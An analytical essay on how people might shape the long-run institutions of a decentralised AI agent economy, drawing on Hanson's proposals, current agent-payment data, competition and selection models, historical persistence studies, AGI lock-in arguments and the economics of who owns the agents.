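# Influencing the long-run institutions of a decentralised AI economy

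## A decentralised AI economy and the ways to influence it

In 2016 the economist Robin Hanson asked what people can do today to influence a world in which robots do almost all the work. He observed that people who discuss the distant future mostly talk about the outcomes they would like, and much less about whether anyone alive now can bring them about. He was not very hopeful, because he thought the effects of most actions would fade over time, like disturbances in a river. Still, he made some proposals for influencing a world with many separate owners and no government over all of them.

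In an AI economy, AI systems or robots do most of the work and make most of the detailed decisions. In a takeaway, for example, software would take the orders, machines would cook and deliver the food, and the owner would only decide whether to open a second branch. Hanson thinks humans might keep making abstract decisions of that kind. He weights each task by what people pay to have it done, so robots dominate the work once nearly all the pay goes to them or their owners.

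An agent is an AI system that pursues tasks, makes deals or spends money with little step-by-step human direction. *The road to agentic commerce* (Vorniceanu, 2026) describes a modest example, Amazon's Buy for Me. The customer approves a purchase in Amazon's app, and an agent then goes through another retailer's checkout.

Institutions are lasting rules or arrangements that govern dealings among many parties. Organisations are bodies with members, assets and aims, and they act within those rules. A shop is an organisation, while the law that lets a customer return a broken kettle is an institution, which stays in force if the shop closes. The distinction is easy to overlook, but it matters here because endowing a foundation creates an organisation without changing any of the rules it operates under.

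Two conditions make such an economy decentralised. Weak coordination means that no authority or agreement can bind all the main parties to a common rule, which is why electrical plugs differ between countries. Dispersed ownership means that many holders share control of AI systems and the income from them, and none has a decisive share. Ownership of private cars is dispersed in this way, and no single motorist can change the traffic by driving differently. Either condition can occur without the other. Cars have millions of owners, yet each country holds all its drivers to one highway code. Three rival firms could own nearly every AI system and still be unable to hold one another to a safety rule.

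### Income and growth when robots do the work

Hanson expects wages to disappear as a source of income. Once robots outdo people at nearly every task, whoever wants a task done pays a robot's owner. People might still find some work, but their wage could not stay above the cost of a robot doing the same job, and that cost may fall below what a person needs to live on. The remaining source of income is property, such as the stock, patents and real estate Hanson mentions. He warns that people without enough assets, insurance or charity could starve.

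He adds that the economy might double roughly every month, compared with about every fifteen years today. He offers the figure as a possibility and does not derive it. The usual argument is that output today depends on workers who take two decades to raise and train, while a robot economy can manufacture its workers. Each round of output can then go into building labour for the next, so growth can run as fast as factories, energy and materials allow.

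An economy that doubles every fifteen years grows by about 4.7 per cent a year, while one that doubles every month grows 4,096-fold (2¹²) in a year. Hanson expects asset values to grow about as fast as the economy does. A holding of $1,000 would then be worth about $4.1 million after a year, and a person who started with nothing would still have nothing. The holder would be much richer in absolute terms, which is what matters for comfort. Influence over institutions probably depends more on the holder's share of the world's wealth, which would be unchanged because everyone else's holdings would also have grown 4,096-fold. Growth at that pace would also strain any slow procedure. If a parliament spent a year on a bill, the economy would be about four thousand times larger when the bill passed than when work on it began.

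### Hanson's proposals

Hanson's most straightforward suggestion is to accumulate resources and entrust them to suitable organisations. People who only want comfort can keep the money or leave it to descendants, while those with larger aims can fund a long-lived organisation committed to stated goals. Hanson notes that investment returns have exceeded economic growth through most of history, so a patient saver could control a larger share of the future economy than of today's, provided the trustees kept spending the money as intended. This argument seems weaker in the robot economy he describes, where assets and the economy grow at about the same rate and the saver's share stays flat.

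He then considers people who dislike the whole structure that a decentralised world would probably produce. If enough of them feel strongly, they might promote large political institutions and press them to adopt strong regulation, backed by monitoring and penalties. He thinks the regulation might have to be global where organisations stand to profit a great deal from the arrangements it forbids. Either part of this proposal could fail on its own, since a world body might be created but not adopt the rules its founders wanted, or good rules might be written when no institution is able to impose them.

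The last proposal is to shape the computer-intensive parts of today's economy, and it rests on a longer argument. Machines might simply slip into the places that people now occupy, in which case firms, cities and professions need not change much. But machines may differ enough from people in cost and productivity to make quite other arrangements more efficient. The best available guide to those arrangements, Hanson argues, is the software that people have already built and watched for decades, above all the largest systems that span many firms and industries. If robot society grows gradually out of such systems, then choices about them now may carry over. Somebody who wants decentralised security in the robot era could promote it in today's computing, and somebody who fears that a few firms will dominate an industry could work against concentration in that industry now. (He expects still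 more of today's arrangements to survive if brain emulations, computer models of particular human brains, come before other robots of human ability.)

The proposals require very different amounts of agreement. One rich person can endow a foundation, and a handful of firms can settle a technical standard. A global regulator would need nearly every major actor to consent or at least submit, and nobody can secure that when coordination is weak. But a regulator that did exist could change the rules directly, while a foundation can only lobby to change them.

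### One ruler or many

The opposite of a decentralised world is one with a dominant institution, a body with uncontested military and economic power over everyone else. The same measure can work quite differently in the two worlds.

Suppose a reformer wants every AI agent to carry the name of a person or firm responsible for it. A dominant institution could order this and keep the rule for as long as it liked. The reformer would do best to focus on the institution's founding, including whom it answers to, what its charter contains, and who can amend it. A mistake there could last a very long time, with no rival to do better.

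When AI agents have many owners, a rule takes hold only where somebody controls access to something those owners want. Vorniceanu reports that Mastercard's Agent Pay scheme requires agents to be registered and verified before they may transact on its network. But an owner who dislikes that condition can try other routes, such as x402, a method for software to pay other software. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* that anyone may join x402 and that it has no authoritative registry. Mastercard's rule may still bind a great many agents, but only because their owners want what Mastercard sells, whereas a decree binds people whether or not they want anything from whoever issued it.

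Decentralisation also changes how bequests and technical standards work. Under a dominant institution, an endowment survives only as long as that institution allows it. Among many owners, no single ruler can seize it everywhere, but its trustees must keep up with rivals who reinvest everything they earn. A dominant institution can also replace a standard by decree. Without one, a standard that everyone already uses may be hard to replace, because anyone who abandons it alone loses their connection to the other users. So although decentralisation makes regulation a weaker way to influence the economy, it doesn't obviously weaken standards.

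Present trends point towards the decentralised case, at least according to *Virtual Agent Economies*, a 2025 paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Google DeepMind. They classify economies of AI agents by whether they were designed on purpose or simply emerged, and by how permeable their boundaries are, meaning how far events inside them affect the human economy and the reverse. A separate currency for agents, for instance, would make the boundary less permeable. That might keep something like the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have set off a sudden market collapse, from spreading to the human economy. They expect that without a change of course, a vast and permeable agent economy will emerge by accident.

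The reason Tomašev and colleagues give is a small example of weak coordination. Permeability results from human choices, yet no single actor controls it. A firm that kept its own agents inside a walled market would presumably lose trade to firms that did not, and the boundary would remain almost as open as before. Tomašev and colleagues want people to design these markets deliberately, but they concede that this is hard because coordination is difficult.

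### How far agents already trade, pay and contract

Very little of this economy exists yet, though AI already steers some shopping. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that traffic from AI services to American retail sites on Cyber Monday, 30 November 2026, was up 91 per cent on a year earlier, and that those visits ended in a purchase 72 per cent more often than other visits did. But Adobe counts people who click on a link, and someone who buys a product on an AI system's advice has not handed the purchase to an agent. Search Engine Journal's *Cyber Monday AI Visits Converted 72% Better Than Other Traffic* (2026) points out that the release also doesn't give AI's share of all visits or revenue. That share could still be small, even after traffic nearly doubled.

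Payment is a stricter test. Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, says consumers use AI to shop but do not yet give agents control of the payment, according to PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026). On an earnings call in October 2026, he called agent commerce "very small" beside the rest of Visa's business and expected it to remain so through the next four quarters. *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) adds that Visa processed 281 billion transactions in the year and did not disclose how many came from agents. It also reports an estimate, cited by Mastercard in July, that agents mediate 0.4 per cent of the world's online purchases by number and 0.2 per cent by value. That estimate is third-hand and "mediate" is a loose word, but the order of magnitude fits what McInerney said.

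Outsiders can count x402 payments directly because x402 leaves a public record. It handles purchases too small for cards, since a fixed card fee of 30 cents would far exceed a one-cent payment. When an agent requests data or computing time, the server replies with a price, and the agent signs an authorisation to pay in a digital token whose value tracks the dollar. An intermediary called a facilitator then records the transfer on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, and covers the ledger's fee.

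Ling and colleagues found 136.7 million of these payments on one blockchain, Base, over the 280 days to 23 June 2026. They totalled $44.1 million, which is what American shoppers spent online in about two and a half minutes at the Cyber Monday peak, according to Adobe's figures. Most of the payments were not ordinary trade. The researchers traced who had funded each wallet and where the money went afterwards, and found that 21 per cent of the payments went from a wallet to itself or round a closed loop. Another 64 per cent passed between wallets in the same linked cluster. The researchers are cautious about this larger group, because a company that legitimately holds wallets for its customers' agents can leave the same trace as someone faking activity.

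The estimate of genuine payments ranges from $188,000, which demonstrably reached a service the researchers could name, to $20.3 million, which includes everything not provably manufactured. Because facilitators cover the fees, an operator can inflate the number of payments almost for free. Ling and colleagues estimate that reproducing the entire count would cost about $356,000. Announcements of hundreds of millions of agent payments are therefore very weak evidence that agents trade with strangers.

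A later study also found little spending. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 30 days of x402 payments on Base at the start of August 2026 and found 11.6 million, worth $639,049, with 16,892 buyers and 84,314 sellers. The total value is about a seventh of the monthly average in the earlier study, but Jin and colleagues used a shorter list of facilitators, which may explain some of the drop. They also counted 386,665 identities in a public register for agents. The blockchain that holds three-fifths of those identities had about one reputation record for every twenty identities, so a large number of registered agents doesn't necessarily mean much activity.

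*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) states that an AI agent cannot own assets, enter a binding agreement or receive payment without a human or a legal entity behind it. Xu is a computer scientist proposing a remedy, so this is not a legal opinion. The proposed remedy is the smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds the buyer's money and releases it when the seller submits proof that the work is done. This replaces the court for jobs whose completion a program can check, such as a computation, but it is much less clear what it does for a job such as painting a fence.

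Builders are nonetheless setting rules before the trade develops. Visa has nearly 50 live AI partners and expects to double that number within months. Hanson's advice to shape computer-intensive sectors early looks most attractive in a small market with unsettled rules like this one, but nobody can yet tell which set of rules will govern the transactions.

### When robots might do most of the work

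Hanson thought there was plenty of time, because he expected robots to need two to four centuries to match humans at nearly all jobs. He doubted AI researchers' forecasts of human-level AI. Those who volunteered public forecasts had been putting it about thirty years away for five decades, and those who answered surveys put it about ten years later. So he instead asked experienced researchers he met how far their own subfield had come in the past twenty years, which they knew at first hand. They typically said 5 to 10 per cent of the way to human ability, with no noticeable acceleration. At that rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years.

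The method's advantage is that people answer questions about what they know. Its weakness is that it extrapolates slow progress in each subfield linearly and separately, but since 2016 one family of methods, large language models, has taken over work that used to belong to many subfields.

Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive depend heavily on which question one asks the researchers. Counted from 2016, the volunteered forecasts give a date of about 2046 and the survey answers about 2056, while Hanson's extrapolation gives a range of 2216 to 2416.

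Even a correct date for human-level AI would not tell us when Hanson's robot economy begins, because that economy also needs machines for physical work and owners willing to hand the work over. The payment figures suggest that this willingness could lag behind ability, with AI systems able to shop competently some time before many people let them pay. But if the researchers' own forecasts are more accurate than Hanson's, people have decades to prepare rather than the centuries he allowed. An endowment or treaty that needs several generations to mature would then not be ready when the robot economy arrived.

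## How competition removes early changes, and what can make them last

Anything people set up before a robot economy arrives must also survive in it. Hanson compares the problem to standing in a river and trying to affect someone miles downstream, where the river meets the sea. Splashing the water, warming it with a torch or dropping in a rock makes no difference there, and a dam only holds the water back until it overflows. A bottle might get there if it is strong enough to survive the rapids.

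A restoring force is a pressure that returns a system to its earlier state after a disturbance. Hanson's example is a city that gains one sandwich shop and soon loses another. Suppose 300 people in a neighbourhood buy a sandwich each day, and a shop needs 100 customers to cover its rent, so the neighbourhood can support three shops. If a fourth opens and takes an equal share, each has 75 customers and loses money until one closes. The newcomer may well survive, so its founder can change who sells the sandwiches, but there will still be three shops.

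For a fourth shop to last, the founder would have to raise demand. If the new shop made sandwiches fashionable and 400 people wanted one, all four shops could stay open, at least until the fashion passed. Hanson accepts in *Long Legacies And Fights In An Uncaring Universe* that a push can move the world into a new stable arrangement like this, but he thinks such chances are rare and that other forces usually counteract the push.

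Inventions are more durable, because a good one keeps its value in very different societies. But if somebody else would have made the same discovery five years later, the inventor has only brought it forward by five years. Similarly, Hanson thinks saving more to speed up growth might only bring about the same future slightly earlier.

Hanson's *Long legacies and fights* (2018) recommends looking for things that are "plastic" now and will be "rigid" later. Plastic things are easy to change, but the next person can change them again just as easily. Rigid things keep their shape, so few people get the chance to reshape them. For example, a surveyor can move a planned road on the map in a minute, but once there are houses, pipes and title deeds along it, moving it means buying out the whole street.

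This advice requires predicting both that something will become hard to change and that it will keep the shape someone gives it now. The unsettled payment rules for AI agents look plastic in this sense, but anyone who shapes them today could be wrong about either prediction.

### How competition wears away a costly practice

In an economy with many owners, the main restoring force is competition. Suppose some owners of AI agents have a person check every large purchase before the agent makes it. The checks prevent some mistakes, but they also slow the business down, and let us say that on balance they are a cost. Write A for the total wealth of the owners who make these checks and B for the wealth of those who don't. If B grows at a rate g and the checks lower growth by c, then after t years

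A(t) = A(0) × exp((g − c)t) and B(t) = B(0) × exp(gt).

Dividing the first by the second gives the odds, meaning the wealth of the checkers for each dollar their rivals hold:

A(t)/B(t) = (A(0)/B(0)) × exp(−ct).

The overall growth rate g cancels out, leaving only the difference between the two groups. The checkers can therefore get richer every year while their share of the economy shrinks towards zero.

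Now suppose the checks reduce the growth rate by 1 per cent of its value. An economy that doubles every 15 years has a continuous growth rate of ln 2 ÷ 15, or about 4.6 per cent a year, so c is about 0.046 per cent a year. The odds fall by a factor of e (about 2.7) in 1/c years, or about 2,160 years. If the economy doubles every month instead, the same proportional reduction has this effect in about 12 years. Checkers who started with half of all wealth would have 27 per cent of it after 12 years and 5 per cent after 36.

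Counting doublings gives the same result. By the time the rivals have doubled their wealth 100 times, the checkers have doubled theirs 99 times, so the odds have halved. That takes 1,500 years at today's pace, or a little over eight years at one doubling a month.

But a hundred doublings would multiply the economy by about 10³⁰, and it is hard to see where the resources would come from. The sun gives off roughly 20 trillion times as much power as humanity now uses. If energy use rose in step with output, the economy would need all of that power after about 44 doublings, or less than four years at one doubling a month. By then, the 1 per cent cost would have reduced the checkers' share of all wealth only from half to 42 per cent, whereas a cost of 20 per cent of the growth rate would have reduced it to about 0.2 per cent. So differences in growth probably eliminate expensive practices but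 may leave cheap ones in place. Selection could still continue after growth stopped, because owners could take fixed resources from one another, and the formula applies whenever their rates of gain differ.

The model makes three strong assumptions. First, it assumes that practices are heritable, so whoever takes over a checker's business keeps checking. If successors drop the practice, or checkers copy their more successful rivals, it will disappear faster than the formula predicts. Second, the model assumes that everyone reinvests their gains. Rivals who spend their extra earnings instead lose their growth advantage, although checkers might spend theirs too. Third, it assumes there is no enforcement. When Mastercard requires every agent on its network to be registered, all the owners there bear the cost, and none can get ahead of the others by refusing.

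If a practice costs nothing, c is zero and its share stays constant under the formula. For example, competition gives no reason to expect driving on the left to displace driving on the right. Someone who wants to influence the long run might therefore do better by choosing among equally efficient arrangements than by promoting an admirable but costly one.

### Three ways to stop the selection

Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, uses the term "evolutionary future" for a world that competition has pushed in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is the spread of agriculture. Farming fed more people from the same land than foraging did, so farming groups could grow larger and tended to win fights with foragers over territory. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, although early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers.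 Nobody could have prevented this, because Stone Age people had no way to coordinate across the world.

Assadi thinks only three conditions could stop such a process. One is a world government, which could ban practices that give their users an advantage. Another is strong multilateral coordination, in which separate parties restrain one another without a ruler. Fishers in Alanya, Turkey, did this on a small scale in the 1970s. They limited the number of licences and divided the fishing area into numbered spots. Each licensed fisher drew a starting spot by lot and moved to the next one each day, and the fishers policed the system themselves.

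The remaining condition is a strong defensive advantage, which lets a group fall behind its rivals without losing what it has. The Andamanese, hunter-gatherers on islands in the Indian Ocean, may have had this advantage for a long time because farmers had no ships good enough to reach them. In the model, a government or an agreement removes the difference in growth by making everyone follow the same practice, while a defensive advantage leaves the difference in place but prevents the richer side from turning its wealth into conquest.

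Assadi turns the three conditions into a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future, supposing that civilisation survives at all:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

Someone who puts these at 70, 60 and 50 per cent gets a bound of 21 per cent. Assadi doesn't argue for any particular numbers. He wants to show that only a person with very confident beliefs could dismiss the possibility, but this seems a little too strong. Somebody who thinks each condition about 80 per cent likely, given that the earlier ones have failed, already has a bound below 1 per cent. (A low bound doesn't make the probability itself low, since a world government might exist and still fail to restrain competition.)

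The bound also depends on an evolutionary future being inevitable when all three conditions fail. The growth figures give some reason to doubt this, because a practice that costs very little might last anyway. Assadi notes that many seemingly costly practices are widespread today, such as strict limits on nuclear power in countries that still burn fossil fuels. Constitutions and religions have also lasted for centuries without any obvious competitive advantage. John Adams wrote in 1787 that the institutions America was making would not wholly wear out for thousands of years, and that if they began wrong, only an accident could put them right.

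Assadi gives two reasons why this slack may be temporary. People can afford costly practices now because incomes are far above subsistence, but they might not be able to if growth stopped and the population kept rising. Technology has also changed too quickly for competition to select the institutions that suit each stage, and slower change would allow more time for this selection. A robot economy might at first be too turbulent for it, even though everything happens much faster there in the selection model. If new technology changes which practices are costly every few months, owners who fall behind may catch up after the next change.

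### Planning for competition

In *Long Views Are Competitive*, Hanson points out that a person who cares only about the next 24 hours can skip work and meals, make art all day and even betray a friend, while someone planning for the next decade has to earn a living and keep friends. A firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals will probably be in business next year, but its chances of lasting several decades are much worse. He concludes that people who care about the distant future should pay more attention than others do to competition, and decide which competing groups to ally with.

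He complains that most people who claim to take long views instead debate what they want and assume that somebody can control competition. He suspects they talk about the long term mainly to signal their values to associates, but he gives no evidence. The advice would be sound even if he were wrong about their motives.

In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, Hanson adds that selection has favoured nations, religions, firms and families that could make later groups resemble them. He thinks it makes sense to ask who has been winning lately and how, and to look for any small advantage. But a winning group may not share the aims of someone who joins it, and if it would have won anyway, joining it may not change much.

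A reader commenting on *Long Views Are Competitive* replies that fierce competition leads to much the same equilibrium whatever anyone does now, so we should concentrate on the cases where competition is mild. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of mild competition, in which a new institution would last, and a 90 per cent chance of fierce competition, in which it would vanish. All the expected benefit then comes from the mild case, so a founder should design the institution for that case, even though it will probably never arise.

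I find the arithmetic persuasive, but the mild period might come only after a fierce one. An institution designed for mild competition would then disappear before it could be useful. Assadi describes how a group could avoid this by competing as hard as anyone until it is safe from rivals, and only then pursuing its own values. In the meantime, its values don't put it at a disadvantage, provided its members really will wait. But Assadi also warns that competition can change what people value, and members who spend a century doing whatever wins may no longer want what the founders wanted.

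### Lasting effects of past institutions

In *Future Influence Is Hard*, Hanson asks optimists whether individuals have always been able to shape the far future or the present is unusual. If they think the present is unusual, he wants concrete arguments for why. Economists have tried to measure the effects of institutions over several centuries, though this is a shorter period than Hanson has in mind.

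Melissa Dell's *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010) is a well-known example. Under the mita, which lasted from 1573 to 1812, Spain's colonial government forced communities within a fixed area to send one-seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines. Dell compared places just inside the old boundary with places just outside it, reasoning that they were otherwise similar. She found that, nearly two centuries after the system ended, household consumption was about 25 per cent lower inside the boundary and stunted growth among children was about 6 percentage points more common. She attributes these differences to the mita area having fewer large landowners and ending up with less education and poorer road connections.

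Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson made a much broader claim in *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001). They compared 64 former colonies and used the death rates of early European settlers to isolate the effect of institutions on income. They argued that colonial powers mostly extracted wealth in places where many settlers died, while settlers built institutions that protected property in places where they survived. They estimated that institutions as good as Chile's could eventually raise Nigeria's income as much as sevenfold. David Albouy objected in a 2012 comment that the death rates used for 36 of the 64 countries came from other countries. When he corrected for this and other problems in the data, the estimates became so imprecise that the confidence intervals were often infinite.

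Morgan Kelly raised a more general problem in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019). Places near one another tend to be alike, so a hundred neighbouring towns may provide far less evidence than a hundred independent observations. A significance test that ignores this will greatly overstate the strength of the evidence. In more than two dozen published studies, Kelly replaced the historical variable with artificial noise that had similar geographic clustering. In most of them, the noise often fitted the modern outcome better than the real historical variable did. Dell's border comparison should be less vulnerable to differences in climate and terrain than a comparison of whole countries, but the villages along a border are close together, so the problem Kelly describes can still affect it.

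I still suspect that some institutions have had effects over centuries, but that doesn't mean anyone intended them. The officials who ran the mita wanted silver and were not trying to affect the height of Peruvian children two hundred years later.

Path dependence means that early events have a lasting effect on which of several possible outcomes is reached. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill looks for effects of this kind that might easily not have happened, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's future, and that predictably change how good we expect that future to be. The mita might meet the first requirement, but two centuries is far too short for the second.

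### How AI could preserve an institution's instructions

The concrete arguments Hanson asked for mostly concern artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) take AGI to mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that it would make lock-in feasible on a scale of millions of years. Lock-in is an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely, such as human extinction or the permanent victory of one set of values.

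A long-lasting institution must first preserve its founders' instructions. Writing does this badly because nobody can ask a dead author about a case the text doesn't cover. We can't ask the Bible's writers, for instance, about a dilemma created by a new technology. An AGI could learn the founders' views by discussing many difficult cases with them, and the institution could store a copy of the AGI to consult later.

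Digital storage can also correct its own errors. Suppose each copy of a digit has a 1 per cent chance of damage, independent of the others. With three copies and a majority vote, the result is wrong about once in 3,400 cases, and with five copies about once in 100,000. The damage is not independent if one fire can destroy all the copies, so the institution would keep them in different places.

Carrying out the instructions is harder because, as Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge, no one yet knows how to reliably give an advanced AI system a chosen goal. They suspect that enough time and effort could solve the problem, partly because developers can test an AI system in many simulated situations and perhaps inspect its reasoning directly. Even then, the system would have to keep learning about the world, which might cause its goals to drift.

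Their remedy is to restart the original whenever a decision is important or unfamiliar. Staff or other AI systems would brief this fresh copy on the case and ask for its judgement. MacAskill likens this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what the American constitution meant. But whoever briefs the copy can strongly influence its answer, so Finnveden and colleagues would brief several copies in different ways and have them discuss the case. They would also frequently reset systems that do routine work.

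The institution would also need protection from outsiders. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it is dominant, and could watch everyone else closely enough to stop them building weapons of mass destruction or a rival of similar strength. Many of the things that brought down past regimes would then no longer be threats. No foreign army could invade, and no human soldiers could join a coup. AI officials would not die and leave their jobs to successors with other ideas, though this may matter less than it seems. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer without ageing.

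They claim that all this is feasible, not that it will happen. They are fairly confident about storing the instructions and defending a dominant institution. They cannot rule out every source of drift, so they are less sure that AI systems would carry out the same aims indefinitely.

MacAskill argues that the founders wouldn't need all of this technology at the start. Leaders with a secure hold on power for ten years could use that time to secure the next 20 years, then use those 20 to secure another 40. He calls the point at which this becomes self-sustaining "lock-in escape velocity".

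Whether the process continues forever depends on how quickly the risks fall. Suppose the leaders have a 95 per cent chance of surviving each period, and the first period lasts 10 years, with each later one twice as long as the last. The chance of surviving ten periods, or 10,230 years, is 60 per cent, and it falls towards zero as more periods pass. If the risk of failure per period instead starts at 5 per cent and halves each time, the chance of lasting indefinitely is about 90 per cent. In the first case, the risk per year roughly halves from one period to the next, so escape velocity requires it to fall faster than that.

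### Lasting arrangements without a ruler

In *Long Legacies*, Hanson suggests that we might affect our distant descendants through institutions of global governance, which might grow, follow humanity as it expands and "entrench themselves forever". But a decentralised AI economy has no global institution of that kind.

In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) make the corresponding objection to Finnveden and colleagues. No entity in history has been a dominant institution in the required sense, so they think the important question is how one could ever come about. Regular elections, separated powers and individual rights exist partly to prevent such a concentration of power. Finnveden and colleagues imagine that most of the world's powers might agree to create and arm the institution. Goldstein and Salib see no reason why groups with different values would accept that, when they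 can already make commitments of more ordinary length through contracts, elections and legislation.

The lack of a precedent is weaker evidence than it seems, because a world government has only been technologically possible for a short time. The objection is still serious. It does not refute the arguments about storage and error correction, but it means they cannot show that an institution will last when it has rivals.

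In a decentralised economy, perfect storage could even aid selection. The model assumes that practices are heritable. This is only roughly true of human institutions, because each new generation of staff alters what it inherits, but it would be much closer to true of an AI-run firm that followed its founders' instructions exactly. If those instructions were costly, the firm would keep following them as its share of the economy shrank, whereas a human firm might adapt.

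Finnveden and colleagues mention the possibility that an AI system's goal might not affect growth, which would help the founders. This could happen if it becomes easy to give AI systems any goal, and systems with different goals are equally good at business. A firm that wants to preserve rainforests and one that wants to build cathedrals could then both reinvest everything for now and grow at the same rate. But this protects only values that their holders can postpone acting on. It wouldn't protect a rule that a person must check every large purchase, because such a rule puts a firm at a disadvantage straight away.

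MacAskill also describes how arrangements could last without a ruler, through defence dominance, where territory and assets are much easier to hold than to seize. Even a weak country could then keep what it had, and a balance among many powers might last indefinitely. Each country could use AGI to make its own constitution permanent, and those constitutions would survive side by side. Past periods of defence dominance were temporary because attackers eventually found ways to overcome castles and trenches. MacAskill thinks advanced technology might make the advantage permanent, especially if people settle other star systems that prove very easy to defend.

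The first division of resources would then be extremely important. If each star system belonged to whoever reached it first, the groups strongest at the start of settlement could hold most of the resources for good. Goldstein and Salib reply that first owners often lose their position without any violence. Rockefeller and Carnegie had huge early leads in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates its world market today. Owners can sell to people who have a better use for the resource, and if they hold out for a higher price, someone may invent a substitute.

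MacAskill allows for trade but expects the final allocation to depend heavily on the initial one. Trade alone seems to support him, since a seller receives something of similar value and stays about as rich as before. Goldstein and Salib have a better argument in substitutes, which can make a holding worth much less even if its owner keeps all of it.

The same applies to institutions on Earth. Defence dominance could protect a company's data centres from attack, but it wouldn't stop customers from switching to a cheaper rival. A company with enough savings could keep following its founders' rules without those customers, but the rules would no longer affect anyone else's dealings.

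## Who owns the agents, and what dispersed ownership changes

A reformer who wants AI agents to behave differently usually has to deal with whoever owns them. Goldstein and Salib distinguish four patterns of ownership. A government might own one dominant system, or a handful of companies might own similar systems and compete fiercely. Cheap models might do most of the valuable work, so that a large part of the population could own AI nearly as good as the best. Or billions of agents might own themselves and sell their labour to buy energy and computing power.

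If a government owns the system, the reformer has to persuade officials, or the voters or allies who keep them in office. A tax would achieve little because the government already receives the system's income. Many governments allow lawsuits against themselves only in limited circumstances. Nobody could buy the system unless the government chose to sell.

Competing companies are easier to influence because they have boards to persuade, assets a court can seize, and shareholders who will often sell to an outsider at a high enough price. Foreign companies are harder to tax. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country whose AI systems belong to a foreign multinational, which charges a tax-deductible licence fee and books the income abroad. In the simulation, corporate tax captures almost none of that income, while a levy on AI revenue works much better, wherever the servers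 are. Income from robots is easier to tax because they are physical machines, and a country can tax what they earn where they work.

When millions of people own their agents, no single owner is worth persuading, and a lawsuit against one doesn't bind the rest. A state could tax them as it taxes other people with a little income from property. Buying out the owners might be hardest. Goldstein and Salib warn that fragmented ownership makes deals expensive and encourages holdouts, owners who refuse to sell until they get a better price. If a project needs the consent of 20 owners, and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them agree is only 36 per cent. With 50 owners, it is 8 per cent. Goldstein and Salib therefore prefer medium-sized holdings to very small ones.

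If agents owned themselves, a reformer would have to persuade the agents directly. A customer could pay them to work differently, but nobody could buy a controlling stake in one. A state could tax them only if it could find their assets, and a victim could sue them only if the courts accepted an agent as a defendant.

### Who owns AI now

Ownership today looks most like the handful of competing companies. Within each company, an owner's share of the income can differ greatly from their share of the control. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60 per cent of the votes at Meta with roughly 13 per cent of its shares, because nearly all of his shares carry ten votes each. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, it announced that Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent of the company, OpenAI's own foundation held 26 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest. Later investment will have changed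 those percentages. But the foundation kept the power to appoint the board.

Computing power is concentrated too. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses data on about 500 machines. Companies owned roughly 80 per cent of the computing power in the data in 2025, up from 40 per cent in 2019, and about three-quarters of the total was in the United States. The data covered perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, and companies have built a great deal since, so the figures are only a rough guide to the present.

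Anyone can already download and run certain capable models, which is some sign of wider ownership. But most people would have to rent computers for serious work, and the owners of those computers could raise the price or cut them off. A person who owns a model may therefore have much less control over an agent built on it than it seems.

### The small owner's problem

Suppose a reform of an AI company's purchasing agents would add $10 million to the company's value, and winning it would cost $100,000 in research, legal advice and campaigning. Write G for the total gain, C for the cost and s for one shareholder's share of the company. If that shareholder pays for the whole campaign, it is worthwhile only when

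s × G > C, or s > C/G.

Here C/G is 1 per cent. Someone with a 1 per cent share would break even, while someone with 0.1 per cent would spend $100,000 to gain $10,000. If a million people held equal shares, each would gain $10 from the reform and none would pay for it alone, even though the total gain is a hundred times the cost. Mancur Olson set out the general problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When everyone benefits from a common effort, each person would rather leave the work to the others.

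In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means described how shareholders in large companies had become so numerous that control had passed to managers who owned very little of the stock. Similarly, a million small shareholders might own an AI company while a few managers decide what its agents do.

Automation could narrow this gap between ownership and control. Fagan explains in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) that owners leave decisions to managers because managers can respond to unforeseen events. If a machine can compute the right decision, owners could write the decision rule into the company's charter and have software follow it. The manager would then be more like a trustee, who mainly looks after the property. Fagan accepts that too much is still unforeseeable to run a whole company this way. A holder of 0.1 per cent would also have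 no more reason to pay for drafting the charter than for any other reform.

Large investment funds gather many small holdings into a big one, but their managers still have little financial reason to pay for the campaign. A fund with 7 per cent of the company would gain $700,000 for its clients from the reform, seven times the cost of the campaign. If the manager charges 0.1 per cent of assets a year, however, the reform raises its fees by only $700 a year. Clients could also move to a cheaper fund that holds the same shares and receives the same gain without paying for the campaign.

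A fund that holds shares in every rival company gains from a reform that costs one company a little and saves the others a lot. Someone who held shares only in the first company would not want that reform. But the fund might also profit if the companies competed less, at their customers' expense.

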